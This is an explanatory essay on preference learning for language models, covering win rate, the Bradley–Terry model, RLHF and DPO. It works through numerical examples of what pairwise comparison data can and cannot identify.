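# The argument that win rate is all that preference data can identify

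## What are preference data, and what is a win rate?

Preference learning trains a model on comparisons. A judge looks at two outputs and records which is better, and the model learns from many such records. Developers of language models (programs that write text by predicting one piece after another) use it because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of the combined effect of preference learning and other stages that follow the initial training on raw text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of unrelated web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

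It is less obvious what the comparisons are evidence of. Researchers have scored preference-trained models in several ways, and the scores can disagree. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) proved in *Preference learning made easy* that, under two conditions, a form of win rate is the only kind of evaluation that rests on preference data alone. Roughly, a win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's response to an opponent's.

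### From prompt to label

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to judge answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. For each question, a language model picked at random from three wrote one answer with access to notes about the person and one without. The participant saw the two side by side and either rated them about equal or marked one of them as "slightly better" or "much better". To train a model to predict people's choices, the researchers kept only the 291 pairs with a "much better" verdict and coded each verdict as 1 or 0.

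Discarding detail like this is normal. Lambert describes early work that collected judgments on an eight-point scale but still reduced them to a binary signal for training. A standard preference record contains a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response the judge preferred. The label doesn't record why the judge preferred it, by how much, or how good either response is on its own. Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

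A win rate needs a rule for ties, and studies use different ones. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) removed ties from its votes on AI-built websites, leaving 6,858 votes. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), which ranks AI-built browser games by having people compare them, counts a tie as half a win for each side, and also does so when the player thinks both games are bad. The half-win rule is more convenient for the arithmetic below.

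### Who chooses what

Zhang and Ranganath start from the process that produces such records. Their Definition 3.1 splits it into four parts:

1. a distribution of prompts;
2. a source of responses for one side of the comparison;
3. a source of responses for the other side;
4. a judge, who prefers one response or the other with some probability that depends on the prompt and on both responses.

The experimenter chooses the prompts and the two sources of responses, which are often the same model sampled twice. The experimenter also chooses the judge (such as paid annotators, the users of a website, or another language model) and words the instructions, but the preferences come from the judge.

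The experimenter's choices can shape a dataset considerably. In the memory study, the researchers generated 100 candidate pairs per participant and presented the 15 with the largest differences traceable to the personal notes. This was a sensible use of each participant's half hour, but the share of wins for personalised answers in such data describes only the selected pairs. It could be quite different across all of that person's questions.

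The judge's part is a probability, even though each label is a plain verdict, partly because people do not repeat their judgments reliably. In the memory study, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68.0%. When the first verdict had been "slightly better", they did so 58.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

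The other reason is that people differ from each other. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) had several people judge the same pairs of summaries. Two judges agreed 65% of the time when both summaries came from well-performing models. They agreed 87% of the time when one summary came from a model whose settings made its output much worse. Most datasets have too few labels per prompt to show such disagreement directly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents an exception, in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts.

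The preference probability, P(a beats b), is the chance that the judge, or a judge drawn from the population, prefers response a to response b on a given prompt. A value of 0.7 might mean that every judge would choose a 70% of the time, or that seven judges in ten always prefer a and the other three always prefer b. If each pair gets only one label, from an anonymous judge, the two cases produce the same data. The preference function gives this probability for every pair of responses to every prompt.

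### Three responses and their scores

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with P(a beats b) = 0.9 and P(b beats c) = 0.6. The definition of a preference probability doesn't let us work out P(a beats c) from these two values. The judge might even prefer c to a, as happens when people attend to different features in different pairs.

The Bradley–Terry model is the usual assumption that closes the gap. It gives every response a score s and takes the preference probability to depend only on the difference between two scores:

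P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead gives a probability close to one. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged.

The calculation is easiest in odds, because under Bradley–Terry the odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and 0.6 is odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds of a over c are therefore 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, a probability of 13.5/14.5, or 0.931. If c's score is zero, b's is 0.405 and a's is 2.603.

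Bradley–Terry requires more than a consistent ranking. A judge who preferred a to c with probability 0.7 would still rank the three in the order a, b, c, but would violate Bradley–Terry. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, if a is preferred to b with probability 0.6 and b to c with probability 0.7, then a must be preferred to c with probability of about 0.778.

Suppose that a model, before any training on preferences, answers this prompt with a 10% of the time, b 50% and c 40%. An experimenter samples it twice for each comparison and collects 1,000 comparisons. About 420 of them will compare a response with itself. About 400 will be b against c, with b winning 240. Another 100 will be a against b, with a winning 90, and 80 will be a against c, with a winning 74 or 75. A different pair of models would change how often each match-up occurs, but the winning fractions, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.931, would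 stay the same because they come from the judge.

### Computing a win rate

A win rate needs an opponent. The anchor is the distribution of opposing responses against which the evaluator compares a model. To find the win rate, draw a prompt, draw a response from the model, draw a response from the anchor, and take the probability that the judge prefers the model's response; then average over all three draws. In symbols, with x for the prompt, y for the model's response and y₀ for the anchor's:

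win rate = E over x, y and y₀ of P(y beats y₀ on prompt x)

where E stands for the average. The anchor can be another model, as in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which compares two versions of Google's Gemma over 900 prompts with this formula. It can also be the model's own earlier self.

Let the starting model be the anchor in the example. Response a meets itself 10% of the time, for half a win; it meets b 50% of the time and wins 0.9 of those; it meets c 40% of the time and wins 0.931 of those. That gives

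0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.931 = 0.872.

The same sum for b is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.500, and for c it is 0.1 × 0.069 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.407.

| Response | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Share of the starting model's answers | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.1 | 0.872 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| c | 0.069 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.407 |

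A model's win rate is the average of its responses' win rates, weighted by how often the model gives each response. The starting model's win rate against itself is necessarily 0.5. A retrained model that gave a, b and c with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would reach 0.584. One that always gave a would reach 0.872, the highest possible win rate against this anchor.

These win rates depend on the anchor as well as the model. The retrained model's win rate drops from 0.584 to 0.211 against an opponent that always answers a, even though the model and the judge are unchanged. *3D GameDev Arena* therefore reports two scores. One is the raw share of comparisons won, which depends on which opponents a system faced, and the other estimates the win rate against an even mix of all the other systems.

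Changing the prompts can affect the win rate just as much. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare its summaries with human-written ones. The model won about 61% of the time. When it summarised news articles instead, again with human-written summaries as the anchor, it won 36%.

This arithmetic doesn't need scores. We used the Bradley–Terry model to fill in one missing cell of the table, but an experimenter with enough comparisons of a against c could have measured that cell instead. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) states the general result that the data determine a win rate without the Bradley–Terry model, provided they determine the preference probabilities for the pairs that actually come up.

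### Three ways to train on comparisons

Most training methods penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training starts from. This KL penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplied by a weight, β. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over the responses the new model gives. In the example, moving to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.154, and always answering a gives 2.303, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.23. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the learned scores are accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

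Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the comparisons, normally by assuming the Bradley–Terry model and finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, subject to the KL penalty. Despite the name RLHF, the labels often come from another AI system.

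Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with both measured against the reference model. The formula that the training minimises also includes the weight β.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses is even simpler. It discards the loser of each comparison and trains the model to imitate the winner, like any other example text.

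### What the data alone support

An evaluator with unlimited comparisons from the example would know every number in the table, but nothing else. The evaluator could calculate many things about the starting model. The model's win rate against an opponent that always answers b is 0.50. Its average Bradley–Terry score is 0.46 if c is scored as zero, but a different choice of zero could make the average any number. Its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher probability, is one in three, because it gives a least often even though a is the favourite over both b and c.

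Researchers have used all these kinds of measures to evaluate models trained on preferences. Each is a correct calculation from the table, though the average score also assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath observe that most of machine learning has an advantage here, because a model that learns by imitation has examples of what it should produce, whereas preference data contain only the outputs of some competitors and a record of which won. The question is what we can conclude about a model from such a record without assumptions about the judge, the responses or what people want.

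## How does the argument for win rate go?

Zhang and Ranganath state two conditions that they think any evaluation based on preference data should meet, and prove that only h-win rates meet both, so they do not go through the rival measures one by one. An h-win rate is a win rate computed after applying a strictly increasing function h, one whose output always rises when its input rises, to each preference probability. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the strength of the argument depends almost entirely on the conditions.

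### The two conditions

An evaluation here is a rule that takes a model M, a distribution of prompts Q, an anchor A and a judge's preference function, and returns one number. We write it as φ(M, Q, A), leaving out the preference function because it stays the same throughout. So far, φ could be anything, such as an average, a maximum or a count of spelling mistakes. Under Zhang and Ranganath's Definition 3.2, an evaluation is grounded if it is both preference-consistent and prevalence-consistent.

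Preference-consistency concerns the simplest possible case. There is one prompt x, the model always answers it with y, and the anchor always answers it with y₀. The evaluation must then be

φ = h(P(y beats y₀ on prompt x))

for some strictly increasing h, and the same h has to serve for every prompt and every pair. The evaluation need not equal the preference probability, but it has to go up whenever the probability does. Zhang and Ranganath's reason is that otherwise a model could get a high value while giving only responses that the judge disprefers.

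Prevalence-consistency is about mixtures. Take two models, M₁ and M₂, and build a third that tosses a weighted coin before each answer, responding as M₁ with probability w and as M₂ otherwise. The third model's value must be the matching weighted average:

φ(wM₁ + (1 − w)M₂, Q, A) = w φ(M₁, Q, A) + (1 − w) φ(M₂, Q, A)

The same must hold for prompts and for anchors. If 70% of the prompts are about cooking and 30% are about law, the evaluation must equal 0.7 times the cooking value plus 0.3 times the law value. If the anchor is a blend of two opponents, the value against it must be the average of the values against each opponent, weighted in the same proportions as the blend.

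Zhang and Ranganath give a reason for each part. An evaluation that breaks the rule for models weights the judge's preferences by a distribution other than the one the model generates from. If it breaks the rule for prompts, it doesn't reflect the prompts the evaluator chose, and if it breaks the rule for anchors, it isn't a comparison with the chosen anchor. These rules are reasonable, though someone who cares mainly about a model's worst answers would reject the averaging.

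### From single answers to an average

Proposition 3.3 is that a rule is grounded if and only if it has the form

φ(M, Q, A) = E over x, y and y₀ of h(P(y beats y₀ on prompt x))

where x comes from the prompts, y from the model and y₀ from the anchor. One direction is quick. Averages are linear in the distributions they average over, so any h-win rate passes the mixture tests, and with a single prompt, response and opponent the average collapses to h(P).

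For the other direction, start with an arbitrary grounded rule and take it apart:

1. The prompt distribution is a mixture of single prompts, each weighted by how often it occurs. By the mixture rule for prompts, φ is the average of its values on the single prompts.
2. On a single prompt, the model is a mixture of models that each give one fixed response. By the mixture rule for models, the value on that prompt is the average of the values of those one-response models.
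3. The anchor is a mixture of one-response opponents in the same way, so each of those values is an average over single opponents.
4. What remains is a collection of cases with one prompt, one response and one opponent. Preference-consistency makes each of them h(P). Putting the weights back gives the formula.

The definition covers mixtures of only two things, but applying it repeatedly extends it to any finite number. This is enough for a language model with a length limit, which has finitely many possible responses. Step 2 also assumes that when there is only one prompt, the model's behaviour on other prompts doesn't matter.

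To see the steps at work, take the retrained model from the three-response example, again with the starting model as the anchor. There is only one prompt, so step 1 has nothing to do. Step 2 splits the model into three, and step 3 splits each of those against three opponents, which leaves nine terms (the brackets show how often each response comes up):

| Model's response | Against a (0.1) | Against b (0.5) | Against c (0.4) |
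|---|---|---|---|
| a (0.3) | 0.03 × h(0.5) | 0.15 × h(0.9) | 0.12 × h(0.931) |
| b (0.4) | 0.04 × h(0.1) | 0.20 × h(0.5) | 0.16 × h(0.6) |
| c (0.3) | 0.03 × h(0.069) | 0.15 × h(0.4) | 0.12 × h(0.5) |

If h leaves the probability unchanged, the nine terms add up to 0.584, the ordinary win rate. If h is the logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), they add up to 0.480. After picking h, the evaluator has nothing else to choose. A second prompt would change only the outermost step. If it made up a quarter of the traffic and the model's win rate on it were 0.7, the overall win rate would be 0.75 × 0.584 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.613.

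The function h has to act on the preference probability itself, before any averaging. Zhang and Ranganath note that applying further transformations later breaks prevalence-consistency. The share of prompts on which a model wins more often than it loses fails for this reason. On the example prompt, a model that always gives a has a win rate of 0.872 and so scores 1, while a model that always gives c has a win rate of 0.407 and scores 0. A model that tosses a fair coin between a and c has a win rate of 0.64, so it also scores 1, but the mixture rule requires 0.5.

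### Where the familiar measures fail

Ranking accuracy is the easiest to test. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang and Ranganath co-wrote, computes it on a fixed dataset as the share of pairs in which the preferred response is more probable. The starting model in the example ranks one pair in three correctly. A model that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 ranks all three pairs correctly. Choosing between these two models by a fair coin toss produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.28 and 0.22. This mixture also ranks all three pairs correctly, but the mixture rule requires two in three.

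Pairs in a fixed dataset may also differ from what the model usually writes. Suppose a model gives responses a, b and c with probabilities 1.5%, 1% and 0.5%, and the other 97% of the time gives a fourth response, d, which always loses to the other three. Its ranking accuracy on comparisons among a, b and c is perfect, but its win rate against the starting model is 0.02.

Reward accuracy measures how often a score, rather than the model's probability, ranks a pair correctly. In RLHF, the score comes from the reward model. For DPO, researchers compute an implicit reward from the trained model. This reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for a response and the reference model's. A tiny change in the model can be enough to rank every pair correctly. Changing the probabilities of a, b and c from 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the starting model to 0.102, 0.5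 and 0.398 raises a relative to b and b relative to c, so the implicit reward accuracy is 100%. But the win rate against the starting model rises only from 0.500 to 0.501.

These models are invented, but implicit reward accuracy and win rate also diverge in real training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. For DPO and one of the other methods, they found little or no correlation between implicit reward accuracy and win rate as judged by GPT-4. The third method showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size.

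Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during a DPO training run. Both rose while the model was still close to the reference model. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. They suspect that training too hard to widen the gap between winning and losing responses damages the general writing ability the model had before preference training.

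*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about taking all this as confirmation of the prevalence argument, that accuracy predicts badly because it counts pairs the model would seldom produce. The study used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models, and measured the improvement with yet another reward model. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. If improbable responses were the main problem, weighting each example by the language model's own probabilities should have helped, but it did not do so consistently.

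A different correction usually did better. Shang and colleagues stopped counting a misranking as an error when all the dispreferred responses still scored below the language model's average, because training tends not to move the model towards such responses. Their experiment concerns reward models as teachers, which differs somewhat from evaluating the finished language model. Still, although ranking accuracy fails prevalence-consistency by definition, that failure may explain only a little of why the measure predicts poorly.

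Average reward belongs to the family if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The logit of P(y beats y₀) is then the difference between the two scores, so the logit win rate is the model's average score minus the anchor's. In the example, with c scored as zero, the retrained model's average is 0.943 and the starting model's is 0.463. The difference is 0.480, the same figure that the nine terms gave. Subtracting the anchor's average also removes the effect of the arbitrary choice of zero.

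If Bradley–Terry fails, average reward can badly misrepresent the judge's preferences. Suppose a judge prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 0.9. An experimenter who collects only comparisons of a with b and b with c, then fits Bradley–Terry scores, will get 4.39 for a, 2.20 for b and 0 for c. A model that always answers a then has a far higher average reward than one that always answers c, although the judge prefers c to a nine times in ten. If the experimenter collects all three kinds of comparison equally often, the fitted scores are equal and every model gets the same average reward, so that evaluation isn't preference-consistent either.

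Judges' preferences do sometimes form cycles like this. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had language models judge answers to the same instructions from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on between 4% and 8.5% of instructions, depending on how closely matched the three models were. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%. After averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders of presenting the answers, they found no complete cycles among 20 models. Milder departures from transitivity remained, though, and Bradley–Terry requires much more than the absence of cycles.

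### A family of win rates

Under Proposition 3.3, each combination of h and anchor defines a win rate, and these win rates can rank models differently.

Suppose Model 1 beats every response from the anchor with probability 0.6. Model 2 beats half of the anchor's responses with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.2. Here are three members of the family, all of which satisfy both conditions:

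| Function h | Model 1 | Model 2 | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (plain win rate) | 0.600 | 0.595 | Model 1 |
| Logit | 0.41 | 1.60 | Model 2 |
| Logarithm | −0.51 | −0.81 | Model 1 |

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so Model 2's near-certain wins count heavily. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the logit rewards small gains near certainty as much as larger ones around 50%. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9935, for example, counts about as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The plain logarithm gives little extra credit for near-certain wins but heavily penalizes near-certain losses, which lowers Model 2's score. The judge's choices determine every number in the table, but the evaluator has to choose which function, and so which row, to use.

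This disagreement can arise even when preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly. For example, the same numbers result if the anchor always gives the same response and Model 2 alternates between an excellent answer, which wins with probability 0.99, and a poor one, which wins with probability 0.2. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley–Terry all members of the family have the same best possible model, which always gives the highest-scoring response. Here, that model would give the excellent answer every time. The members differ on models that fall short of this, which in practice means all models.

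The choice of anchor can reverse a ranking too. Suppose one model always gives a and another always gives c. Under the circular judge, their win rates are 0.9 and 0.1 against an opponent that always gives b, but 0.5 and 0.9 against an opponent that always gives a.

The choice of anchor considerably affects real leaderboards. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor for ranking the others on a benchmark of 750 prompts. They compared each ranking with one based on human votes, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With the same language model as the judge throughout, agreement ranged from 0.324 with OpenAI's o3 as the anchor to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B.

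Some of that spread comes from a shortage of useful data. The strongest model in the set, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those comparisons showed almost nothing about how the others compare with each other. Middling models made better anchors. More prompts would fix this part of the problem, but not the instability that Xu and colleagues found, where the order of the models changed with the anchor because the judge's preferences were not transitive.

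### The claim and its predecessor

In the abstract of their paper, Zhang and Ranganath describe a form of win rate as the only way to evaluate a model that "respects both preferences and prevalences". This fairly summarizes Proposition 3.3, if "respects" means meeting Definition 3.2. In a looser summary for a general audience, they define win rate as how often a model's output beats a competitor's, and call it "the only evaluation metric that respects the properties of the preference data being collected". That definition describes the plain win rate, the member of the family with h as the identity, but the proof applies equally to the logit version and every other member.

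Azar and colleagues had already proposed almost the same formula. Their training objective averages Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over prompts, the model's responses and an opponent's responses, then subtracts a KL penalty. Ψ can be any function that never decreases, so it may have flat stretches, which h may not. Apart from that difference and the penalty, the objective is an h-win rate. They also used the plain win rate, which they called "total preference", and proved the link between the logit version and average reward under Bradley–Terry, for which Zhang and Ranganath credit them.

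Azar and colleagues arrived at the formula by generalising RLHF and DPO. They wanted an objective that did not have to replace preference probabilities with scores, and they argued that the identity was a good choice of Ψ, partly because it keeps the values bounded. They did not claim that other kinds of evaluation were illegitimate. Zhang and Ranganath contributed that claim and the two conditions from which they derive it.

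## Is win rate all that the data identify?

Comparisons usually reveal much more than a model's win rate, and sometimes they don't reveal the win rate at all. Zhang and Ranganath call h-win rate "the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone". This could easily be misread as saying that comparisons reveal only a model's win rate, which Proposition 3.3 doesn't imply.

### What identification means

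A quantity is identified if the distribution of the data determines its value, so that unlimited data would reveal it. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) call two explanations observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution of data, and a quantity identifiable if it has the same value under all observationally equivalent explanations. If a quantity isn't identified, collecting more data won't determine its value.

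If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the preference data in the three-response example identify the gap of 2.20 between the scores of a and b, but not a's score itself, which depends on the arbitrary choice of zero.

If an experimenter repeatedly compares a with b, a's share of the wins approaches P(a beats b). The data therefore identify the preference function on the compared pairs, and any quantity calculated from those probabilities. Win rate is one such quantity, but so are ranking accuracy and the share of prompts on which a model wins more often than it loses, whatever their merits as evaluations.

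Preference data can also distinguish between judges who give a model the same win rate. Suppose one judge prefers a to b with probability 0.9 and a to c with probability 0.931, while for another judge these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.869. A model that always answers a has a win rate of 0.872 against the starting model under either judge, but the two judges' comparison records would differ.

A defender of the strong reading might correctly reply that win rates against other anchors would separate the two judges, since the win rate of one fixed response against another is the preference probability for that pair. But an evaluator who knows all these win rates knows the whole preference function, and so can calculate the other quantities too.

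*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) calculates three kinds of ranking score from the same preference probabilities. One is a system's average win rate against the others, and another comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The third is the time a hypothetical rater would spend on each system if they kept switching between systems according to the preference probabilities. On votes about 20 chatbots, the three scores produced somewhat different rankings. The data identify all three scores, so more votes would not settle which one to use.

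Preference data do not identify other things that people would like to know, such as how good the responses are for anyone. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the data also do not identify how far a choice reflects value rather than inattention.

### From records to probabilities

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the records themselves, each consisting of a prompt, a winner and a loser. They define the conditional preference distribution as the chance that y is the winner, given that the record is about y and y′:

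ω(y beats y′ on prompt x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

Here P(x, y, y′) is the share of records with prompt x in which y won and y′ lost. In the example, b won 240 of its 400 comparisons with c, so ω is 240/(240 + 160) = 0.6. If a pair never occurs, the formula divides zero by zero.

This is the preference function as far as the data show it, provided that the verdicts don't affect which records are kept. Frauen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, calling it "missing at random", as statisticians do. Filtering can break it. Suppose a judge rates response a "slightly better" than response b 40% of the time and "much better" 20% of the time, and rates b "slightly better" 10% of the time and "much better" 30% of the time. The judge prefers a with probability 0.6. If the experimenter keeps only the "much better" verdicts, as the researchers in the memory study did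 when training their predictor, a wins only 20 of every 50 remaining records. The filtered data identify a win rate of 0.4, which wrongly ranks b above a.

### When scores can represent the preferences

Nothing so far has required the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly when each response to a prompt can be assigned a positive number, called its strength, such that for every pair in the data, the odds of one response beating the other equal the ratio of their strengths. In the example, strengths of 13.5, 1.5 and 1 work for a, b and c, since the odds are 13.5/1.5 = 9 for a over b, 1.5/1 = 1.5 for b over c, and 13.5/1 = 13.5 for a over c.

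They also find that the Bradley–Terry model always holds if the winners come from one distribution and the losers from another, independently of each other once the prompt is fixed. A developer can arrange this by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's and always labelling the strong model's answer as the winner. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the strong model writes it than the weak one. If the strong model writes a response 30% of the time and the weak one 10%, its score is log 3, or about 1.10, even if no judge has read it.

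The guarantee no longer holds when the winner and loser depend on each other, for example when someone makes the winner by editing the loser. Another common method that creates this dependence is to sample N candidates, pick the best as the winner, and take the loser from the same batch. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model generally cannot represent such data exactly.

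### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

Reward models are usually fitted with Bradley–Terry whether or not it holds. Theorem 5.2 of Pukdee and colleagues describes what this produces. The training loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the scores give to the recorded winner. They show that it equals

loss = C + Z × E over compared pairs of KL(ω, q)

where C and Z don't depend on the scores, and for a pair with true probability ω and fitted probability q

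KL(ω, q) = ω log(ω/q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − q)).

This divergence is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the judge's actual preferences, with each pair weighted by how often the experimenter compared it. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the fitted model reproduces the true probability for every compared pair. Otherwise, the result depends on the experimenter's choice of pairs as well as on the judge.

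To see how, we can change the example so that the judge prefers a to c with probability only 0.7, which violates Bradley–Terry. The table shows the best fits to unlimited data from two experiments. The pairs occur as often as the starting model produces them in the first experiment, in the ratio 100 to 400 to 80, and equally often in the second.

| Pair | Judge's probability | Fit to the starting model's pairs | Fit to equally frequent pairs |
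|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.9 | 0.791 | 0.8 |
| b beats c | 0.6 | 0.573 | 0.5 |
| a beats c | 0.7 | 0.836 | 0.8 |

When all pairs are equally frequent, the fit gives b and c equal scores, although the judge prefers b. The starting model's pairs include many more comparisons of b with c, so the fit to those pairs gets closer to 0.6.

Even when the scores get individual probabilities wrong, the wins they predict for each response add up to its actual wins at the best fit, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The fit to the starting model's pairs therefore gives exactly the right win rate for always answering a against the starting model, 0.78, even though all three probabilities in that column are wrong. Against an opponent that always answers c, it gives 0.836 instead of 0.7. A neural reward model can't adjust each response's score separately, so in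 practice even the win rate against the starting model would be approximate.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with 16 items. They built one set of preferences that obeyed Bradley–Terry and one that didn't, with the same closest-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for both. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the closest-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences obeyed Bradley–Terry, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. More data would have reduced both errors a little further, but could not have eliminated the second.

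### A pair that nobody compared

If the experimenter asks the original judge to compare a with b and b with c, but never a with c, the data identify the two probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. Bradley–Terry fits them perfectly and gives 0.931 for the missing value. But it would fit any two probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 equally well, so the fit is no evidence that 0.931 is right. A judge with the same two probabilities who chose c over a in nine comparisons out of ten would produce the same data.

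Without Bradley–Terry, P(a beats c) can be anything from 0 to 1. The win rate of always answering a against the starting model is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × P(a beats c) = 0.50 + 0.4 × P(a beats c)

so it lies anywhere between 0.50 and 0.90. This is the worst-case method that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990 for missing outcomes. As *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019) explains, it replaces the unknown term with its lowest possible value and then with its highest. Stronger assumptions about the judge narrow the range:

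| Assumption | P(a beats c) | Win rate of always answering a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| The judge doesn't prefer c to a, given a over b and b over c | 0.5 to 1 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| The preference for a over c is at least as strong as either of the other two | 0.9 to 1 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.931 | 0.872 |

Xu and colleagues found cycles in language models' judgments, which shows that even the mildest of these assumptions can fail on a single prompt.

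The evaluator can still calculate or bound some win rates without them. Always answering b has a win rate of exactly 0.50, and always answering c has one between 0.40 and 0.50. So always answering a is at least as good as either, although the margin could be zero. The retrained model, which gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, has a win rate between 0.50 and 0.59. The range is narrower because this model has moved less far towards a. The logit version of win rate has no finite range, because the logit is unbounded as the missing probability approaches 0 or 1.

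### Models that write something new

Training is supposed to change what a model writes, so it tends to make this problem worse. Suppose the trained model always gives a response d that appears nowhere in the data. Its win rate against the starting model could be anything from 0 to 1. Bradley–Terry doesn't help, since nothing connects d's score to the others. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical result that, for a fixed list of items, comparisons determine the scores up to a constant if the items form a strongly connected network, in which a chain of wins leads from any item to any other.

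A long response from a trained model is nearly always new in this sense. Reward models can still score it because they calculate scores from features of the text, which lets them apply what they learned from other responses. How well this works depends on the data. Pukdee and colleagues measure it with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two scoring functions that the reward model could learn, we can divide how much they disagree on the training pairs by how much they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio. If it is zero, two scoring functions can agree on all the training pairs, or come as close to agreeing as we like, and still disagree on the test responses.

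In one experiment, researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on general-purpose instructions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The two datasets that emphasise safety had the lowest connectivity to the test and the lowest accuracy, 74.0% and 74.8%. A third dataset, SHP, had the highest connectivity and reached 78.4%, even though its reward model separated winners from losers less widely. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82.2%. Four datasets are too few to establish a relationship between connectivity and accuracy, and the test labels came from another reward model, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

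With best-of-N sampling, the data can cover a new model's responses. The method draws N responses from a reference model and returns the one with the highest score, so it can't return a response that the reference model couldn't generate. When the reference model is also the opponent, comparisons between independent samples from it therefore cover every pair that can arise. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* requires this coverage to identify the win rate without assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

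An evaluator can then estimate the win rate by reweighting old comparisons. In the example, best-of-2 with a scorer that ranks the responses correctly gives a, b and c with probabilities 0.19, 0.65 and 0.16. The starting model's probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, so a comparison gets a weight of 1.9 if the starting model answered a, 1.3 if it answered b and 0.4 if it answered c. These weights give a win rate of 0.556. The method works only if the two responses in each logged pair are independent draws, so it can't be used on data like the memory study's, where the researchers selected pairs for their differences.

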